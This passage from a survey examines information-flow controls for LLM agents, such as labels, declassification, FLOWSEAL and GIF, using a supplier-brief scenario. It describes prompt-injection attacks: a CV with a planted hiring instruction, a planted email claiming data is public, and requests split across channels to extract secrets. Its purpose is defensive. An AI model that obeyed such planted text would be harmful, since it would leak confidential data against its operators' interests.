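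The agent must branch before it opens the file because, as Kravchenko and colleagues prove, once a label is too restrictive for a message, further reading cannot make the message permissible. Their system's utility ranged from 64.2% to 91% in 6,600 test episodes, and they observed no successful attacks in the 1,320 episodes that tested its protection. As with FIDES, the main session's choices can still reveal a little about the prices.

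### Regenerating the answer from fewer sources

Isolation doesn't help once the price list is already in the context. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose a method for that case. For the variant B brief, it would work like this:

1. The model writes the brief from everything in its context.
2. The program leaves out the price list and calculates how likely the model would be to write the same brief without it.
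3. If the brief is almost as likely without the list, the model writes a new brief from the remaining sources.
4. The program returns the new brief with the lower label and discards the original.

The comparison uses perplexity, which is 1 divided by the average probability that the model gives each token of the brief (a geometric average). A higher perplexity means the model finds the text more surprising. The program may lower the label if

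perplexity without the list − perplexity with the list ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. Siddiqui and colleagues set it to 0.2 in their agent tests. Suppose the average probability is 0.50 with the list and 0.48 without it. Perplexity then rises from 2.00 to 2.08, and the program can go ahead. If the probability falls to 0.40, perplexity rises to 2.50 and the brief stays confidential.

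The protection comes from writing the brief again, not from the comparison. If the program wrongly concludes that the price list didn't matter, the new brief may be worse, but it cannot repeat a price from a list the model did not receive. This holds even if a planted instruction distorts the comparison.

This approach requires correct labels on the remaining inputs. If the agent searched for certain web pages because of the price list, those pages can carry some of the list's influence into the new brief. The outcome of the comparison can also leak information, because an outsider who sees a public brief could infer that the list made little difference to it.

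Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of Llama 2, a 2023 model. In the news test below, the model answered questions using pairs of reliable and unreliable articles. In the agent test, it used search results, emails or calendar entries.

| Test | Cases where a better label was possible | Improved by the 7B model | Improved by the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 647 of 3,465 | 57% | 39% |
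| Agent conversations | 20 of 40 | 85% | 95% |

A simpler option is to ask the model which sources it used. In the agent test, this improved the label in 45% of cases with the smaller model and 80% with the larger one. On a harder test with 14 documents per question, each with its own label, the search found exactly the right combinations of sources 86% of the time, compared with 13% for asking the larger model.

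Dropping a source that the answer needs can lower the answer's quality. In the news test, this happened in 23% of the cases where the smaller model's label improved. The agent test was more encouraging. When a better label was possible, the rewritten answers were about as close to the correct ones as the originals were. But 20 conversations is a small sample, and all three test sets concern short answers. A longer answer, such as a two-page comparison of suppliers, has many more places where one figure from the price list could matter.

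The method also needs extra calls to the model. With only public and confidential labels, one comparison and one new draft are enough. When labels are lists of permitted readers, the number of combinations to check can grow exponentially with the number of documents. An attacker can plant distracting text that keeps the program from improving the label, which wastes the company's time but leaks nothing. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could support this method, but they left it out for simplicity.

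Siddiqui and colleagues point out that if a company knows in advance what label the output must have, it can withhold the more restricted sources from the start. This suits the supplier brief, where the analyst in variant B wanted a public post all along, so the agent could have written it in a session without the price list. Searching for influential sources is more useful when someone later decides to share an internal document.

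### Estimating influence inside the model

*GIF* (Geometric Information Flow; Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original output and estimates how much each part of the prompt influenced it. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF estimates how much the probabilities for the next token would change if the embeddings of one passage shifted slightly.

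To make this precise, let U be a small random change to the passage, with variance τ, and let Y be the next token. The flow is the mutual information I(U; Y), which measures how much someone who sees the token learns about the change. Calculating it exactly is impractical for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues use

GIF(τ) = ½ log det(I + τM)

Here I is the identity matrix, and the matrix M describes how strongly each possible change to the passage affects the next token's probabilities. They prove, with a computer-checked proof, that

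I(U; Y) ≤ GIF(τ) + o(τ) as τ → 0

The term o(τ) becomes negligible compared with τ as the changes get smaller, so for very small changes the estimate understates the flow by at most a negligible amount.

In one example, an agent screens a job applicant whose CV contains a planted instruction to recommend hiring at $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to that instruction, 27 to the company's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

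The proof is less reassuring for confidentiality than it may sound. A company wants to know whether the brief would have been different if it paid €3.90 for a bearing instead of €4.12, and replacing one price with another is not a tiny shift in the embeddings. The difference matters most when the model is confident. With two possible next tokens, GIF's signal is proportional to

p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the token that the model chose. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99, about 25 times weaker. If the price list makes the model almost certain to rank supplier K last, GIF may find very little flow from the list, even though the list settled the ranking. Xu and colleagues found such confidence to be common: in one of the models they tested, one output in five left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens.

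GIF's results are also weaker for confidentiality. Štorek and colleagues tested whether GIF's ranking of influential tokens could separate runs with a violation from runs without one. The figures below are the chance that a run with a violation scores higher than one without, averaged over six models and using the 50 highest-ranked tokens. A figure of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AgentDojo (integrity) | MSB (integrity) | AgentDAM (confidentiality) |
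|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| RTBAS, based on the model's attention | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

A score of 0.75 is useful for deciding what a reviewer should look at, but too low to justify removing a Confidential label automatically. The scoring also relied on the benchmarks' own record of which tokens were secret or planted.

Štorek and colleagues use the ranking to highlight the most influential passages for a language model judge, which then decides whether to allow the action. With this help, judges performed 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as when they read the whole log. When they saw only the top passage, they used 63% to 73% fewer tokens on the two integrity tests. However, the final decision depends on a model's judgement, and an error can release the original text with the secret still in it.

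Sightline, the tool that Xu and colleagues built, measures how much attention the model pays to each input while writing. Models often read text they don't use, so Sightline is trained on labelled examples to recognise which patterns of attention indicate real use. The developer chooses what share of the inputs that affected the output Sightline may miss. With that share set to about 1%, Sightline removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through an integrity check.

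The miss rate is an average, and it applies only if new prompts resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker has no reason to write prompts that do. A rate of 1% for each input can also add up over a long session. If 20 confidential inputs affected an agent's outputs and the misses were independent, the chance of missing at least one would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

For a public post, rewriting the brief without the price list is therefore a safer way to remove the brief's label than estimating how much the list influenced it. Such estimates are better for choosing which briefs a person should check.

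### Over-classification in government

Governments have long experience of over-labelling. The US Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, partly in response to the 9/11 Commission. According to the Act's findings, over-classification interferes with information sharing and makes security more expensive. The equivalent in a company would be a buyer who negotiates without a useful brief because its label bars them from reading it.

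Over-classification may also make people less careful with real secrets. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Potter Stewart warned that if everything is classified, the system will be "disregarded by the cynical or the careless". His warning was an informed opinion rather than a measurement, and the 2010 findings don't isolate the effect of excess labels on compliance. The closest experimental evidence is that Anthropic's testers refused less often as they saw more permission prompts, but they were approving commands, not handling classified files.

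US policy leans against this risk by leaving doubtful information unclassified, the reverse of Microsoft's suggested Confidential default.

### When a needless restriction is cheaper than a leak

Defenders of a strict join can reply that a needless restriction costs a few minutes, while a leak may be impossible to undo. For a single brief, this is usually right. Let p be the chance that the brief contains a secret, D the damage if it gets out, and c the cost of a review. If the review reliably catches the secret, it is worthwhile when

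p × D > c

If, for illustration, a leak costs €200,000 and a review costs €40, review pays for itself when more than one brief in 5,000 contains a secret. If a leak costs only €2,000, the threshold rises to one in 50.

The argument is weaker for a large number of briefs because of approval fatigue. Suppose that an agent writes 1,000 briefs, of which five contain a secret. A full join sends 600 to a reviewer, including all five. Finer tracking sends 300 but misses a small share of the secrets. All of the figures in this table are invented to show how the costs interact:

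| Policy | Cost of reviews | Expected leaks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | €0 | 5 | €1,000,000 |
| Full join, reviewer catches 90% | €24,000 | 0.5 | €124,000 |
| Full join, reviewer catches 50% | €24,000 | 2.5 | €524,000 |
| Finer tracking misses 1%, reviewer catches 90% | €12,000 | 0.545 | €121,000 |
| Finer tracking misses 5%, reviewer catches 90% | €12,000 | 0.725 | €157,000 |

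If the reviewer is equally careful under both methods, finer tracking that misses 1% of secrets saves only €3,000 compared with the full join. At a 5% miss rate it costs €33,000 more, and the two methods break even at about 1.3%. Saving the reviewer's time is therefore a poor reason to accept a tracker that can miss secrets, at least when leaks are this expensive.

The reviewer's attention matters far more. If the catch rate is 50% with 600 reviews but 90% with 300, even the tracker that misses 5% is much cheaper than the full join. No study has measured how reviewers' accuracy changes with the number of briefs an agent sends them, so a company would have to measure this itself, for example by adding known test cases to the queue.

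The table also leaves out work that people abandon because of a label and tasks that agents fail to complete under strict checks, as happened in tests of FIDES. Including these losses would make the full join look worse. They matter most when a leak would do little harm, as with a brief whose only secret is which three suppliers the company compared.

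## Who may lower a label, and on what evidence

Over-labelling would be less of a problem if companies could reliably remove labels that no longer fit. All three views require a way to do this, so the remaining dispute is over who decides and what they need to know first.

### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, a survey of research on deliberate release, sort the proposed rules by four questions: what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. For variant B, a company might answer them like this:

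- What: the ranking of the three suppliers, but none of the prices behind it.
- Who: the head of purchasing, who is responsible for the price list.
- Where: only through the publishing tool, which checks labels.
- When: after the company has signed a contract with the winning supplier.

A rule that controls only one aspect of a release can still let data leak. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a policy that lets a shop release up to four digits of a card number with each purchase. The policy limits what the shop releases but not who picks the digits, so an attacker can ask for different digits each time and assemble the whole number. An agent that publishes a new supplier comparison every month could gradually reveal a price list in the same way.

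### Robust declassification

*Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced a condition that covers anyone who can influence the decision to release information, as well as the person who approves it. Under this condition, an attacker who interferes with a system should learn no more from its releases than an attacker who only watches.

To express this for an agent, let a and a′ be two versions of the text that outsiders control, such as a web page with and without a planted instruction. Let run(d, a) be the outcome of a session with company data d and outside text a. The condition requires that, for all such texts and data,

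if run(d₁, a) ≈ run(d₂, a), then run(d₁, a′) ≈ run(d₂, a′)

where ≈ again means that the public parts match. Suppose d₁ and d₂ again contain different prices for a bearing. With an ordinary page, the agent publishes the same brief in both cases. If a planted instruction makes the agent add the price, the two briefs differ and the condition fails. The condition does not forbid releases as such. A program that always publishes the company's average price, whatever the web pages contain, would satisfy it.

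This condition matters more for agents than for most software. In an ordinary program, outsiders usually control a few known inputs, such as the fields of a form. An agent reads outsiders' text in the same stream as its instructions, so a single web page could influence whether, what and where it publishes.

An attacker can put a justification for releasing data in the content an agent reads. The Record describes an attack on OpenAI's Deep Research agent in which the attacker claimed in a planted email that an employee's personal details were public. An agent's belief that something is public is therefore poor evidence for releasing it.

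Even when the decision to publish is trusted, the released data must be free of untrusted influence, as Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006) require in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*. In their example, an attacker determines which of two secrets a program copies into a variable, and a trusted step then releases that variable. The same could happen in FIDES if the quarantined model reads the price list and a hostile page together. The planner's decision to post the brief would be trusted, but the attacker could have made the model include the prices.

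Applied strictly, this requirement would stop the release of any confidential brief that also drew on web pages by strangers. Myers and colleagues therefore let someone endorse untrusted data. In their example, a customer chooses which of two pieces of information to buy. The customer influences what is released, but the seller is happy with either choice as long as the customer pays.

A reviewer could endorse the supplier brief after checking its text. In the system that *The LLMbda Calculus* describes, an endorsement has no effect if the program reached it because of untrusted data, so a hostile page can't trigger its own approval.

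Robust declassification protects only secrets, so a brief that repeats a planted claim, as in variant C, can still satisfy the condition.

### Releasing a fixed choice

One way to limit an attacker's influence is to limit the form of the answer. Costa and colleagues add the type of an answer to its label in FIDES and rank types by how much information they can carry:

yes or no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

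A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer from a confidential source into a sink where it would block free text from the same source. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits. Three suppliers can be ranked in six ways, so a ranking carries at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. In variant B, one model could read the price list and return only one of the six rankings, while another wrote the rest of the brief from public pages.

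However, the number of bits does not measure the harm. In variant D, a single bit reveals the whole secret, which is whether the company plans to acquire a supplier.

Repeated questions are another problem, because Sabelfeld and Sands point out that testing many times whether two values are equal can eventually reveal an entire secret. If a price has 1,000 possible values, guessing them one at a time could take 999 questions, but asking each time whether the price is above a chosen value would find it in at most ten. The company therefore has to limit both the types of question the agent may ask and the number.

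*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to actions. A model can propose a value, such as a file path or a time interval, but trusted code checks it and releases it for one field. Free-form explanations remain untrusted data. This is sensible for small values but offers no way to release a two-page brief.

### Recorded sources with a separate checker

FLOWSEAL, the privacy safeguard in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, can release free text. It combines a record of sources with a model that inspects the output:

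1. The company registers its sensitive records, with their owners and the people who may receive them.
2. Software between the agent and its tools notes which of these records the agent reads. A summary inherits the restrictions of every record it draws on.
3. When the agent tries to send or write something, the software looks up the recipient. It allows messages to trusted recipients, blocks those to banned ones and refers the rest to a checker.
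4. The checker is a separate model call that receives only the relevant records and the proposed text. It answers SAFE or BLOCKED without an explanation, because an explanation could reveal what is in the records.

The agent cannot skip the checker, and the checker never receives the conversation in which someone may have misled the agent. The record also specifies which secrets the checker should look for. In variant D, the company could register the acquisition plan so that the checker could compare the passage on share ownership with that plan.

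The researchers tested FLOWSEAL against people who disguise a request for private information as ordinary work. They compared it with a detailed prompt that tells the agent to verify identities and obtain consent. The figures show the share of sensitive items that leaked:

| Attack | Consent prompt | FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to fill in its part of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Ask it to delete the false entries from a mixed list, which reveals the true ones | 75.6% | 2.3% |
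| Split the request and the disclosure between two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

With FLOWSEAL, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% under the consent prompt. With a simpler prompt, it completed 75.9% but leaked 13.3% to 54.7% of items under the same three attacks.

Both the record and the checker were necessary. When the researchers replaced the checker with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, leaks in the first attack stayed low at 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. This was partly due to the test's design, since every recipient was unknown and the owners ignored requests for permission. When the rule instead allowed every message to an unknown recipient, leaks rose to 24.9%.

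Agents under FLOWSEAL also shared too little when sharing was appropriate. In a test where the owners gave permission whenever the agent asked, they delivered 32.7% of the authorised items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under four other defences, mainly because agents under FLOWSEAL asked for permission less often.

These results don't show how well FLOWSEAL would handle the supplier brief. The harmless tasks, such as requests for general advice, needed no sensitive information, so they didn't test whether FLOWSEAL could release a publishable fact from a confidential file. The tests also exclude prompt injection, so they don't show whether text from a hostile page, as in variant C, could make the checker return SAFE. FLOWSEAL's confidentiality proof holds only if the checker never wrongly returns SAFE, and the researchers found that paraphrase was its main weakness.

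*SafeFlow* (2026) gives the model less authority, letting it point out evidence for a release but not authorise one by itself. Štorek and colleagues do let a model decide, because their measure of influence cannot show whether the influence is harmful. For example, a private fact may have shaped an email because the user wanted the recipient to know it. That limitation is a good reason to consult a model, but it only weakly supports letting the model publish confidential data unsupervised.

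### Permission for a single release

A release can also be limited to one delivery. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that runs agents and controls their access to files, tools and networks. When an agent tries to send confidential data to a destination that requires approval, the software prompts a person to approve that delivery only.

The approval is tied to the recipient, the versions of the source files, their labels, a deadline and a digest, which is a short code computed from the brief's exact wording. If the agent changes a sentence after the analyst has approved the brief, the digest no longer matches and the software blocks the brief from being sent. Sending the brief uses up the approval. If the connection fails and the software can't determine whether the brief arrived, it counts the approval as used and does not retry automatically.

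The brief stays confidential throughout, so sending it to anyone else requires a new decision. Changing the label permanently requires a separate right, which the agent cannot request through its standard memory tools. Approval also doesn't make the text trustworthy. If the company requires trusted content for an action, the person approving the release cannot waive that requirement.

Kravchenko and colleagues likewise limit each decision to one tool call, whether a rule, a person or a second model makes it. They treat removing secrets as a separate job for a program that produces a clean copy, so permission to send a file does not include permission to change its label.

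Single-use approval works best for a named recipient. Once a brief is on a public page, anyone can copy it, so limiting the release to one delivery does little. Tying the approval to the exact text still helps, because it stops a hijacked agent from swapping in another version. In Zhang's main test, there were no unauthorised actions and no wrongful refusals in 33 tasks. The test covered how the software enforces approvals, but not whether people approve the right releases.

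Microsoft's sensitivity labels rely more on the user's stated reason for lowering a label. The reason can help a later investigation, but nobody has to check it before the file is sent. "Contains only public information" would sound equally plausible for variants A and B. "Uses only the three annual reports" is better because a reviewer can compare it with the recorded sources.

The agent shouldn't write the reason, since a hostile page could influence the wording. Software outside the model can fill in the sources, the recipient and the exact text, leaving a person to judge whether the release is appropriate. That person should be someone responsible for the restricted information. The analyst can decide whether to reveal their own request in variant A, but permission to read the price list in variant B doesn't entitle them to publish its contents.

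### Proof that something is already public

Software can sometimes establish that data is public without relying on the agent or asking a person. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes such a test for web addresses, meant to keep an attacker from making an agent leak a secret through the address it opens.

OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, collected by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. The agent may automatically open an address that exactly matches one in the index. For any other address, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation.

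OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites inadequate because many sites forward visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also add to approval fatigue.

The index is good evidence because nothing in the conversation affects it, including a planted claim that an address is public. An attacker who publishes addresses in advance can't include a secret they don't yet know.

OpenAI's guarantee covers only data in the address itself. The page may still contain false claims or hostile instructions, and Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* warns that small leaks remain possible. OpenAI has since added Lockdown Mode, which Willison (2026) describes as a setting that limits outgoing network requests.

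The same test could work for exact copies of documents. Suppose the agent saves a supplier's annual report in the private workspace. Software could compare the copy's digest with that of the report on the supplier's website and label the copy Public if they match. This would fix the location rule's odd treatment of downloaded reports, although publishing the copy could still reveal which supplier interests the company.

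A new brief has no earlier copy to match. Software could instead look for each of its sentences in a collection of public text, P. But even if

s₁ ∈ P, s₂ ∈ P, …, sₙ ∈ P

it does not follow that the whole brief, (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), is in P. The selection and order are new, and, as the US compilation rule recognises, a combination can reveal something its parts do not. The variant D brief could pass a sentence-by-sentence test and still hint at the acquisition. A harmless brief in the agent's own words would fail it.

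Being in a public index doesn't make a document harmless either. *The Silent Spill* (2026) studies leaks of sensitive data in public collections of web addresses. Opening an address that is already public reveals little new, so the problem is limited for links. Republishing a leaked document can do more harm, as with the price list that a thief posted on a forum.

Searching the web for the brief's text could leak it, so the company would have to check the brief against its own copy of public pages. That copy must be older than the session. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could publish a secret and then cite the publication as proof that it was public.

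### A combined procedure

A company could combine these methods as follows. The evidence supports the individual parts, but none of the studies tests the whole procedure.

1. Start each new file with an internal label, so that staff can read it but outsiders cannot. If a source is more restricted than that, the file takes the stricter label.
2. Record every source outside the model, including the analyst's request. Treat an unlabelled source as restricted until someone labels it.
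3. Allow automatic release only if the record is complete and every source is public. If the agent used a restricted source, write the brief again from public sources in a new session. If the brief needs the restricted source, ask its owner.
4. Give a separate model the exact text, the recipient and any relevant restricted records. The model can block the release or refer it to a person, but its approval alone cannot lower the label.
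5. Let software release low-stakes material, such as a table of published revenues. Require a person to approve anything that publishes the company's opinions, profiles individuals or draws on a restricted source. Tie that approval to the exact text and destination.

The public record in step 3 is a necessary condition for automatic release, but it isn't sufficient, because public sources can still produce a harmful result. The procedure would treat the four variants like this:

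| Variant | Recorded sources | Content and recipient check | Decision | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: public pages only | Public request and pages | Finds nothing private and notes that the suppliers can read the post | The analyst checks the claims and approves the exact text | The ranking weakens the company's position in negotiations |
| B: price list opened as well | Public request and pages, confidential price list | Compares the brief with the price list | Write it again without the list, or ask the list's owner | The analyst has seen the prices and chooses criteria that reflect them |
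| C: planted instruction on a page | Public request and pages, as in A | May notice the instruction | The analyst checks the claims against other sources before approving | A false claim is plausible enough to pass |
| D: request reveals an acquisition | Confidential request, public pages | Looks for hints of the plan | The deal team refuses, or waits until the plan is public | Someone has labelled the request public |

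Variants A and C have the same recorded labels, so the company can't safely exempt A from review unless it can reliably detect planted text. Reviewing A makes it slower to publish than it would be under a pure source rule, but the review protects against false claims as well as leaks. The extra reading seems worthwhile for a two-page brief in the company's name.

Variant D still depends on the analyst labelling the request correctly. As a safeguard, the approval form should include a direct question about whether the brief could reveal unannounced plans. A general question about whether the brief is safe to publish would be easier to answer without thinking.

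The procedure is also weak against a series of small releases. FLOWSEAL warns that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless. The checker therefore needs to know what earlier releases revealed, in addition to checking each message against the original records.

Even in a single brief, a reviewer can miss a hidden message, such as a price encoded in a ranking. Sabelfeld and Sands propose the principle of non-occlusion, which is that a permitted release must not mask another leak. Writing the ranking without access to the price list removes that risk, so the procedure is to try a new draft before asking for an exception.

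Finally, a recipient check may not identify everyone who can obtain the data. Zhang notes that software can't stop a trusted recipient from forwarding a file. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and even those messages could leak data when the user viewed them.
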